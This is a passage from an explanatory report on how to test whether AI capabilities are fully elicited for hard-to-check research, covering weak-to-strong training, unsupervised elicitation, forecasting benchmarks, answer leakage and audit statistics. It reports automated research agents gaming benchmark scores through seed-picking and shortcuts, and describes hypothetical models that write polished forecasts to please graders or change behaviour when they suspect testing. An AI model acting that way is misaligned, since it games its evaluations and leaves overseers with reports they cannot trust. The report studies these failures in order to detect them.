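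The agents found other shortcuts too. They tried many random seeds (the starting values that make training runs differ) and kept the luckiest. On maths problems, they noticed the most common answer was usually right. On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the teacher and student unnecessary. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Still, the agents had tuned their methods against the test scores for days, so the 97% is probably too high.

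Applying the methods to data that the agents had not worked on was a better test. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding, still about twice the human result. Another method recovered 75% on maths but worsened performance on coding. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that this method depended heavily on the large model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on coding.

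The gains did not carry over to a production model. The researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The method estimates how often the weak teacher errs on different kinds of example and corrects its labels accordingly. It had reached a PGR of 78% on the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that they did not draw out the large model's preferences well enough. They had asked it only to choose between A and B, without reasoning first. They also tried only one method once, so the result is weak evidence that the methods cannot work at that scale.

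A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), reports better transfer on a different measure. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on data unlike the training data and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours and a single attempt. However, the study measured how much known faults decreased, so it does not show that the agents' earlier PGR gains would transfer.

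### Labels that fit together

Unsupervised elicitation does without the weak teacher as well, so the model has to label the examples itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their algorithm internal coherence maximization (ICM). It gives each possible set of labels D a score:

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

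xᵢ is an example, such as a maths problem with a proposed solution, and yᵢ is its label, such as "true" or "false". P is the model's probability for that label given all the other labelled examples. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled "true". The constant α, which usually starts at 50, sets the relative weight of the two terms.

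Wen, Ankner and colleagues give an example with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Suppose the labels are false, true, false, true. They all follow the ordinary meaning of "harmless", so the model might give each one a probability of 0.9 when it sees the others (the probabilities here are illustrative). The score is then 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. If we swap the last two labels, the set no longer follows one concept. If the model then gives each label a probability of 0.4, the score falls to about −183.

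Labelling all four claims "true" is a problem, however. This pattern is very easy to predict. If each label has a probability of 0.95, the score is about −10, and the contradictions lower it by only a few points. The meaningless labels would win. The algorithm therefore also repairs contradictions directly during its search:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
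2. Pick another example. It may already have a label, so the algorithm can correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls, accept it only with a certain probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

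The last step keeps the search from getting stuck with a poor early choice. With the published settings, the algorithm would accept a change that lowers the score by 5 points about 61% of the time at the first iteration, but about 5% by the 128th. On average the search needs two to four iterations per example. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it produced.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested ICM on Llama models that had received only their initial training. The models checked solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judged answers to questions that people often get wrong (TruthfulQA), and chose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers (Alpaca). They also guessed an author's gender, a task described below. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on each kind of label.

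| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) | 65.2% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) | 77.0% |

With a plain prompt, the same models scored about 48% on GSM8K and 60% on TruthfulQA. From those baselines, ICM recovered roughly 96% of the gap on both. The researchers found this suspiciously good, so they copied the data into a new file without labels and reran the algorithm to make sure no labels had leaked. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on a Claude model.

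The author-gender task comes closest to imitating work that people cannot judge. The model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and must pick the man's. Five human annotators were 60% accurate on a sample of 100 pairs, while ICM reached 80%, the same accuracy the model reached with true labels. Using human labels for this task would have left much of the model's ability unused. The researchers could measure this because the bloggers had stated their gender, which provided true labels that readers could not supply.

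They also designed a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one did. They then asked the model which poem was better, without mentioning the sun. ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun and it could not learn this preference without labels.

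ICM can therefore only find concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning prominent in how it represents the examples. If a laboratory has an unusual idea of what makes research valuable, ICM may instead label proposals by a different standard that is already salient to the model.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. This result is harder to interpret because the scores came from another model's judgement, not from hidden true labels.

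### Conditions that make the methods fail

Easy-to-hard generalization falls between using weak labels and using no labels, because the model trains on reliable labels but only for easy tasks. The method assumes that the standard of correctness the model learns from easy tasks also applies to hard ones.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that both approaches looked good partly because researchers had tested them on convenient data. In the usual benchmarks, the most salient difference between examples is whether they are true, about half the examples are correct, and every question has an answer. The team built datasets that lacked these properties and tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

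In bootstrapped prompting, one of the prompt-based methods, the model labels some examples, then relabels them with those labels in its prompt, repeating this for several rounds. The researchers report that this often produces labels about as accurate as those from ICM and takes much less compute.

Other methods used linear probes, which calculate a truth score from a model's activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes a text). The researchers gave the model each claim twice, once marked as true and once as false, and compared the activations. A method called CCS searches for a probe that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Another, PCA, picks the direction in which the two versions' activations differ most. The easy-to-hard probe learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

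The researchers used random probes, a plain prompt, and prompts with random labels as baselines. The ceilings were prompts and probes given the true labels. The unsupervised probes also had a small advantage. An unsupervised probe can separate true claims from false ones without identifying which group is true, so the researchers chose whichever way of labeling the two groups gave the better result. They couldn't do this on a real target task, where nobody would know which way was better.

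**Other salient features.** The researchers took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and added a sentence such as "a professor said the answer is 42". The professor agreed with a randomly chosen solution, so the sentence contained no useful information, but most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added unusual punctuation to one of the solutions, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed the tense, most stayed within 2. They suspect that an expert's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

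The same problem appeared with naturally occurring features. One dataset contains political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods mostly sorted the statements by political leaning, as intended. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all of them still sorted by political leaning. On a dataset of news comments, most methods picked out toxic comments when the prompt asked for sexually explicit ones.

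A method designed for an even mix of true and false examples may have trouble when one kind is rare. If only 10 of 1,000 programs are malicious, an algorithm that searches for the clearest way to divide them will probably divide them by some other property, such as length.

The researchers tested this on sequences of ten computer commands that were either safe or part of an attempt to install malware. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which never uses those examples, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

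Many of the scores were low even when the training data was balanced, with half the examples malicious. Canavan and colleagues attribute this to other salient features, such as answer length. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA got worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, but did as well as before or better when all of them were wrong, which the researchers called surprising. Imbalance can clearly lower scores, but it is hard to predict when it will.

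**Questions without an answer.** The researchers also mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high or low truth scores to the solutions and intermediate ones to the opinions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* measures this with a ratio:

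relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²].

Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the truth scores for the maths solutions and the political opinions, and μ_G and μ_P are the average scores. If the averages are equal and the method is equally confident about both groups, the variances are the same and the ratio is 50%. If the maths scores instead have a variance of 4 and the opinion scores stay close to the middle, with a variance of 0.25, the ratio rises to 94%.

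Every method without access to true labels stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Those methods were good at recognising correct solutions but were nearly as confident about matters of opinion. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the liberal answers as correct, while CCS instead learned to distinguish maths from politics.

The experiments did not include any weak-to-strong methods or methods that fine-tune the whole model, such as the full version of ICM. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and they are much weaker than those of 2026. Mixing school maths with political opinions is also unrealistic, as the researchers acknowledge. The results show that these weaknesses exist, but not how often they would affect today's best models.

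### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the methods more robust. One combined unsupervised and easy-to-hard training, so a probe had to find a consistent way of dividing the hard examples and also answer the easy ones correctly. The researchers hoped the easy labels would rule out features such as political leaning.

The other remedy was to add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in case at least one had found the truth. In one version, each probe got a positive weight if it agreed with the combined result so far on more than half of the examples, and a negative weight otherwise. In another, probes that did well on the easy task got more weight.

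Both remedies helped sometimes. Combinations of PCA probes were the only method not misled by political leaning when the prompt specified factual correctness, but they did not solve the similar problem with toxic comments. No combination was reliable across all the tests.

One plausible reason for this is that the easy labels can only rule out a feature that shows up in the easy examples. Statements about which of two numbers is larger don't mention professors, politics or malware, so a probe that relies on the professor's opinion could still do well on them. Another is that combined probes can agree because they have found the same wrong feature. If most of them have, weighting them by agreement strengthens that feature.

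### From the test task to the target task

Suppose a laboratory wants to use ICM to train a model that judges funding memos. ICM recovered about 96% of the gap on school maths, but this result supports using it on memos only if the maths task had the same features that could make ICM fail on memos.

Hiding the labels on maths problems probably didn't reproduce the difficulties of judging memos on research strategy. Right and wrong maths solutions differ mainly in correctness, but memos also differ in tone, length and how well they fit prevailing opinion, any of which may be more salient to the model than the quality of the advice. Good research strategies may be rare, so the examples could be mostly bad ones. Some choices between research lines may have no correct answer. The internet also contains many solved maths problems but few strategic decisions with a reliable verdict on whether they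 were right.

The laboratory could look for test tasks that do have these features. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) recommends testing on proxies that played no part in training, as well as on new examples from a proxy used in training. The experiment with AI agents shows why both are necessary. On maths and coding, tricks that exploited patterns in the data also worked on the held-out test questions, including harder ones and ones from a different source, so new questions were not enough to expose the tricks. The researchers found the difference between 94% on maths and 47% on coding only because they applied the method to both.

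Bowkis and colleagues propose test tasks that are much closer to research. They would take finished research projects that postdate a model's training data, train the model on various proxies, and see which proxy most improves its work on those projects. More projects would be available for older models, because more research has appeared since their training data ended. The test would use real research problems with known results, although a finished project only shows the outcome of the line of research someone chose to pursue.

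The laboratory will get no warning if the method fails on the memos, however closely the test task resembles the real one. In the experiment with political statements, the methods produced confident labels that were mostly about political leaning, and the researchers noticed only because they had the true labels for comparison. The laboratory would see equally confident labels for its memos but have no true labels to check them against. Canavan and colleagues call this silent failure. Their example is a method meant to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method doesn't work, nobody may find out until it fails catastrophically.

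## Tasks whose answers arrive later

Testers will eventually be able to label some claims in the laboratory's funding memo true or false. For example, the memo may include a prediction that a new test for deception will still work on a larger model by next June. A tester can record that prediction now and score it in June. This is the other kind of temporary evaluation. When researchers hide known labels, they have to keep the answers away from the method. Here, nobody knows the answer when the model responds, so it can't leak, but the tester has to wait for it.

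Before the test, the tester has to fix each question's wording, its closing date and the source that will settle it. She should also run all the elicitation methods on the same day, since a method run a week later can draw on an extra week of news. *FutureWorld* (2026) automatically stores an agent's searches and final probability, looks up the outcome on the scheduled date and then fills in the reward, so the same record can be used for testing or training.

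### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the laboratory asks the model for four forecasts with a plain prompt, then for the same four with a harness that gathers evidence first (the figures are illustrative).

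| Prediction | Plain prompt | Harness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deception test works on a larger model | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| Another group publishes a similar test | 50% | 70% | Yes |
| The new dataset is ready by March | 40% | 10% | No |
| Training costs fall by half | 70% | 90% | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.265** | **0.238** | |

The harness did better on the first three questions, but one confident mistake erased most of its lead. If training costs had fallen by half, the scores would have been 0.165 and 0.038. A single event can change the scores this much, so a serious comparison needs far more than four questions. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, which beats the plain prompt here.

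If an event has a true chance p, given what anyone could know at the time, and the model answers q, its expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Better elicitation can shrink only the first term. The second term comes from chance, and for an event with a 70% probability it adds 0.21 to even a perfect forecaster's expected score. Zero is therefore not a sensible estimate of the best achievable Brier score, and the gap between a model's score and the best achievable one remains unknown. But when two methods answer the same questions, the second term is the same for both, so the difference between their scores is still a fair measure of which one elicits more.

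Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 38 prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They put 100 yes-or-no questions to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. The best prompt, which asked for frequency-based reasoning, lowered the Brier score by only 0.014 compared with a plain request, and no improvement was statistically significant. Two prompts made forecasts significantly worse. One of these, which asked for Bayesian reasoning (starting from an initial probability and updating it on the evidence), raised the score by 0.030.

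The Bayesian prompt also produced the most decisive forecasts, on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. A grader who saw only the answers might well have preferred these forecasts. A second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, also found no prompt that reliably helped. These models are old, and the result concerns only prompt wording, so search, more computation or training might still have drawn out much more capability.

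Training on outcomes seems to improve forecasting. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports substantial gains in accuracy and calibration from reinforcement learning on events that had since resolved. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) Some of such a gain could come from exposure to more information. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) therefore compares its trained model with both the original and a copy trained on randomised outcomes. If the trained model outperforms that copy, that is evidence that it learned from the real outcomes.

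### Forecasts that resolve too late to reward

A developer who wants to reward three-month forecasts for accuracy has to wait three months for each reward. *Recursive forecasting*, Arun's 2026 proposal from Redwood Research, uses an imaginary model called Requiem to describe what could happen if developers don't wait. Requiem always received its reward soon after answering, so outcomes could determine the reward only for forecasts that resolved within about a month. For longer forecasts, a reward model scored how good the answer looked.

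In August 2032, a user asks the AI model Requiem who will win November's presidential election. The answer is more polished than Requiem's one-month forecasts, which tend to be dry and hedged. But within weeks events diverge from it, even on points that Requiem's short-range record suggests it could have predicted. Requiem is largely capable of good long-range forecasts but has never had an incentive to make them. A tester who scored only its one-month forecasts would miss this problem.

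Arun's remedy is to break the long forecast into a chain of short ones:

1. On 7 August, ask the model to predict the answer it will give on 7 September to the question in step 2.
2. On 7 September, ask what it will forecast on 7 October. Reward the August answer according to how close it came to this one.
3. On 7 October, ask who will win. Reward the September answer in the same way.
4. On 7 November, reward the October answer according to the actual result.

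Suppose the model puts a candidate's chance of winning at 55% in August, 62% in September and 70% in October, and the candidate wins. If each forecast is scored against the next one, and the last against the result, the squared errors are 0.0049, 0.0064 and 0.09. Each reward comes within a month of the forecast.

Only the October forecast meets the real result, but in theory that is enough to keep the whole chain honest. In October, the model does best by giving its true probability. In September, it does best by giving the average of what it might say in October, and if the October answer will be honest, this average is just its September probability that the candidate wins:

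E[E(Y | October) | September] = E(Y | September),

where Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The same reasoning carries back to August.

The scheme closely resembles temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning that moves each estimate towards the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s), the August forecast, is 0.55, and V(s′), the September forecast, is 0.62. The immediate reward r is 0 because there is no result yet, and γ is 1 because later results count in full. With a learning rate α of 0.1, training would move the August estimate to 0.557. But Arun mainly wants to draw out an ability the model already has. A model that understands how it will earn its reward might forecast better before any training.

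A comment on *higher order forecasts*, an essay about forecasting platforms, already suggests a chain for human forecasters. They have little incentive to bet on an event in 2050, but they could bet on next year's forecast of it.

### What the chain assumes

The proposal is meant for a model that seeks reward soon, and it would not help with one that mainly tries to please its reader. It also works only if the model believes that the developer will carry out the scoring as described. If the model suspects that it is being tested and will receive no reward, it may go back to writing whatever it expects a grader to like.

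The final label must also be sound. In Arun's example, a model is asked which technique for auditing AI systems will prove most effective, and the developer measures success on models with deliberately planted faults. The model could earn full reward by naming a technique that finds planted faults but misses real ones. The developer must also keep control of the rewards until it assigns them, so the method is a poor fit for questions about whether AI systems will seize that control.

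Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose several AI companies ask the model whether their competitors will stay cautious, and it predicts that most will speed up. Each company then speeds up to avoid falling behind. The forecast is scored as fully correct, though the companies might have stayed cautious without it. Any forecasting scheme has this problem, but it gets harder to manage if the model also acts in the world between forecasts.

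Whether errors accumulate along the chain depends on their kind. An error from knowing too little about elections enters only once, however many steps there are, but a bias in every answer accumulates. Suppose the model always adds 3 percentage points to its prediction of the next forecast. The October forecast is then 3 points too high, the September forecast 6 and the August forecast 9, and a chain of twelve monthly steps would be off by 36. Arun expects this linear growth if the reward is a Brier score. With a logarithmic score, the same sort of bias could compound exponentially. Training should counteract the bias, since each step produces an error to learn from, but how quickly would depend on the strength of the bias and the efficiency of the training.

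Arun reports no experiment. The nearest evidence is in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), which reports that models learned better from prices on busy prediction markets than from final outcomes, apparently because a single outcome depends so much on chance. An intermediate forecast can therefore be a good training target. But a market price pools the judgements of many people with money at stake, while Arun's chain relies on later answers from the same model. A laboratory could test the proposal directly by asking a model for both plain and chained forecasts in August and scoring both in November.

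### Avoiding the wait

Most researchers use backtesting instead of waiting for answers. They ask a model to predict events that have already happened but that it should not know about. One example in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model sees news only up to 15 January, and the answer comes from later articles.

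Some backtests come closer to research. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict experimental scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, from descriptions of the experiments. They collected 2,290 results from published papers and removed the dataset names and scores. On the 1,523 results from 2025, which postdate the models' training data, GPT-5 was off by 14.6 points on average. Always guessing the overall average would have given an error of 23.0 points. Seven computer scientists also made 20 predictions each. They were off by 19.6 points, while GPT-5 was off by 13.6 on the same questions.

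Park and colleagues also varied the elicitation. GPT-5's error rose to 15.5 points when it did only minimal reasoning. In a separate comparison, a literature search tool lowered its error from 14.7 to 14.0. The same tool raised Qwen3-32B's error from 19.6 to 20.8, though that model averaged less than one search per question, while GPT-5 averaged about three. In their live test in September 2025, GPT-5 predicted 79 results from papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Its error with search was again 14.0, so leaked answers probably don't explain the main result.

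*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict how researchers will receive scientific ideas. Its tasks include predicting which of four papers from the same conference and year will collect the most citations, predicting which award tier a paper will reach, and identifying which of several anonymised papers a given professor wrote. The benchmark has more than 30,000 instances. Each model answers once from the question alone and once as an agent that can search a frozen collection of earlier evidence but has no internet access.

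With a limit of 50 messages, the agents gained about 10 percentage points on citations and almost nothing on awards. On the questions about professors, they went from near zero to about two-thirds correct. Some of that jump came from extra evidence rather than better elicitation, because the models without tools could not see the professors' earlier publications. Comparing agents with limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages isolates elicitation better, since the evidence stays the same, and most models improved a great deal with more messages. Of the 1,759 agent runs that Ye and colleagues examined, 28.7% hit the limit before finishing, often because the agent was repeating itself, so the scores probably understate what the models could do.

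The award results support the same conclusion. Picking one of the four tiers at random would be right 25% of the time, but on papers from 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.5% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0%. Ignorance alone would not usually produce scores that low. Unfinished runs or a consistent tendency to choose the wrong tier seem more likely.

Ye and colleagues call their benchmark "semi-verifiable" because citations and awards can be checked but are only imperfect signs of a good idea. Citations depend partly on visibility, and important work outside the mainstream may take years to collect any. If the laboratory used this benchmark to choose a model for its memo, it might get one that is good at recognizing fashionable ideas.

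Redwood Research has proposed tests that are closer still to the work people care about, but there are no results from them. One is to train a model only on data from before a very early date and see how it tackles problems that people have since solved. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1880 could plan experiments on the luminiferous aether, and a physicist today could judge the plans far better than experts of the time could. However, so little text survives from before 1880 that the model would probably be weak, and its results might not carry over to a modern one.

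Another proposal uses unpublished research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk hold unpublished work that may resemble the research that is hardest to check, and a tester could see whether a model reproduces or improves on it. This avoids the problem of training cutoffs, as long as the ideas have not spread in other ways. However, a match would show only that the model agrees with those researchers, and a model with a better idea might get a low mark.

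Forecasting can also test how fully a model's capabilities have been elicited for unfamiliar strategic work. Redwood Research imagines a model that has never trained on forecasts and must make them as well as it can, with huge resources. A well-elicited model might fine-tune a copy of itself for the job, allow for differences between that copy's training data and the real questions, and combine several approaches. Accurate forecasts would then be some evidence that the model applies its full ability to such work. Training it directly on forecasts would weaken much of this evidence, because the model might learn tricks that work only on forecasts.

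### Leaked answers

Every backtest is vulnerable because its answer already exists and can reach the model. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this often happens.

Sometimes the wording of a question reveals the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model with a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not yet be confirmed, and a model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

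Web search causes more trouble because pages from before the cutoff can contain later information. Testers usually tell the search engine to return only these earlier pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, a page gave the answer outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One page was a missile database from 2017 that its owners had kept updating. Another was an old article with a new headline in the sidebar. Omissions can also reveal answers. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, so a model could infer that there hadn't been one.

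A tester could mistake leaks like these for better elicitation. On 93 questions where at least one page revealed the answer, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 with no documents, 0.242 with clean ones and 0.108 with the worst leaks. A tester who trusted the date filter would conclude that search had more than halved the error, although clean pages barely reduced it. El Lahib and colleagues chose these questions because they leaked, so the average distortion across all questions would be smaller. They also used the same model to find the leaks and make the forecasts, which may have affected the result.

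Better filters reduce leaks but don't eliminate them. An audit of *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting benchmark that filters search results by the date of the facts in them, found leaks in 137 of 10,000 remaining results. A forecaster may read many results per question, and if leaks occurred independently, 50 results would have about a 50% chance of including at least one. Filtering content also can't fix the ranking of results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, they found the city's Institute of Virology near the top, presumably because of what happened later.

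The model may have learned the answers in training, because the cutoff date that developers state for the training data is only approximate. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping once the prompt said that its cutoff was November. Paleka and colleagues concede that the model may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not reliably work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). It is safer to use only events from after the model's release.

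### Biased questions and lucky bets

A test without leaks can still be a poor measure of forecasting in general. About half of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a well-known benchmark, come from one database of armed conflicts and follow two templates. Questions that researchers generate from old news have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset and gave it no news. It still answered up to 80% of the four-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing.

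Many other questions come from prediction markets, where a model with search can find the current odds and repeat them. Paleka and colleagues suggest showing every forecaster the market's odds and measuring how much each forecaster improves on those odds.

The Brier score can also favour the wrong skill. Paleka and colleagues consider a test in which half the events have a 50% chance and the other half a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but modestly improves the score on the 50% events, from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better (lower) overall score of about 0.1. If the laboratory cares most about rare disasters, it should score those questions separately.

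When a tester compares many elicitation methods, the best score can be due to luck. Suppose 100 questions about American policy in 2025 all depend on the 2024 election. An honest forecaster would allow for both results, but one that assumes a winner will score very well if it is right and very badly if it is wrong. A tester who tries dozens of methods and keeps the best will probably pick one that bet on the right candidate, and her 100 questions may give her little more evidence than a single question would. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with a new starting date.

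They claim that published forecasting results are hard to trust, but do not claim to have shown that the results are too high. A flaw shared by two methods may also leave their ranking unchanged. This is less likely when one method searches the web more than the other, because that method will also find more of the leaks.

### From next month to next decade

Backtests increasingly cover only short-term forecasts. Developers release models sooner after the training data ends and replace them faster, which leaves fewer months to draw questions from. Paleka and colleagues warn that success at short-term forecasts may not predict success at long-term ones.

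Which forecaster is most accurate can depend on how far away the event is. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), several leading models had better Brier scores than the prediction market when the event was far off, but the market was more accurate close to the event because it reflected breaking news sooner. Similarly, a harness that is good at finding the latest headlines might score best on a one-week test without improving a five-year plan.

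Past long-range forecasts by people offer little help here. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed such forecasts and found that forecasters had rarely stated their confidence as a number. Most of the forecasts also had no simple baseline for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the accurate ones were difficult to make.

### The option not taken

Suppose the model behind the funding memo has an excellent record even on long forecasts. The memo gives research line A a 70% chance of producing a usable method within two years and line B a 40% chance, and it recommends A. The laboratory funds A, which succeeds, so the forecast for A gets a good score. The laboratory can't score the forecast for B because it didn't fund B, which might have produced something twice as valuable. The quality of the choice depends on V(A) − V(B), where V is the value each line would have produced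 with the funding, and the laboratory sees only V(A).

More decisions of the same kind don't solve this. A model could underrate every line it rejects, and its record would still look flawless after a hundred memos if its forecasts for the lines it recommends were perfectly calibrated.

In a simulation, researchers can compare the results of different decisions made from the same starting point. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a simulated business that can be reset to the same morning. Four different policies then continue from that morning with the same random events, so any difference in outcome comes from their decisions. Adding formulas for stock shortages and advice on wholesalers to an open model's prompt increased its rate of beating a reference run from 8.3% to 37.5%, which revealed an elicitation gap in its business decisions.

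A laboratory can't rerun a research field from the same starting point. It could sometimes fund a line of research that the model rejected, to get labels for a few of the missing forecasts, but each would take perhaps a year's work. Even then, the money and people would come from other work, and the laboratory would not see what they would have achieved there. Redwood Research also expects good strategic decisions to be harder to test with historical examples than research progress. If this turns out to be the only obstacle to handing work over to AI systems, Redwood suggests that people keep making those decisions for a time and accept falling behind competitors who let AI systems make them.

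## Checking outcomes on part of the hard tasks

People can check a model's answers to some hard tasks by trying them out, which is called an outcome evaluation. For example, if a model proposes a new way to train honest models, a laboratory can implement it and see whether it works. Labeling a forecast only requires waiting, but labels from outcome evaluations require money and skilled work, so a tester can usually afford them for only a fraction of the tasks. The conclusions she can draw about the rest depend on how she chose that fraction.

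### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a model has written 2,000 short research plans, and an AI grader passes 70% of them (the figures are again illustrative). Experts can find out whether a plan works by carrying it out, but the laboratory can pay for only 100 trials. It draws 100 plans at random and gets these results:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 58 | 14 | 72 |
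| Grader fails | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The laboratory could report the experts' 60% and ignore the grader, but the grader's verdicts on the other 1,900 plans contain some information too. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to use both. For a success rate, it amounts to

estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ + (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − fⱼ).

The first sum runs over all N = 2,000 plans and the second over the n = 100 audited ones. The grader's verdict is f and the experts' verdict is y, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The estimate is 0.70 + (0.60 − 0.72) = 0.58, or 58%.

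Because the laboratory chose the audited plans at random, the grader's average on them should match its average on all the plans, apart from chance. The grader's terms therefore cancel in expectation and leave the true success rate:

E[f] + E[y] − E[f] = E[y].

This is true however bad the grader is. The grader passed 72% of the audited plans but only 70% of all plans, so the audited batch was probably a little better than average. The estimate is therefore slightly below the experts' 60%.

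The estimate is also more precise than the audit alone. If the 2,000 plans are themselves a sample of the model's work, the squared standard error is approximately

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

The first term is 0.21/2,000, or 0.000105. For the second, y − f is −1 for the 14 false passes, +1 for the 2 false failures and 0 for the other 84 plans, so its variance is 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456. Dividing this variance by 100 gives a second term of 0.001456. The two terms add up to about 0.00156, so the standard error is √0.00156, or about 4.0 percentage points. This calculation ignores the small overlap between the two samples. The audit alone has a standard error of √(0.24/100), or 4.9 points. Experts working without the grader would need about 154 trials to match the combined estimate's standard error, so using the grader saves about 54 trials.

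A poor grader can make the estimate worse. If it had made 21 false passes and 9 false failures, the correction would still be −12 points, but the standard error would rise to 5.4. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, fixes this with a tuning parameter λ that controls how much the grader counts:

estimate = λ · (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ + (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − λfⱼ).

At λ = 0 the laboratory uses only the audit, and at λ = 1 it uses the original method. The laboratory calculates the best λ from the data. For the 100 audited plans in the table it is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 58.6% with a standard error of 3.7 points. If the grader's verdicts were unrelated to success, the best λ would be zero and the grader would save no trials. This could easily happen with research strategy, where graders are weakest.

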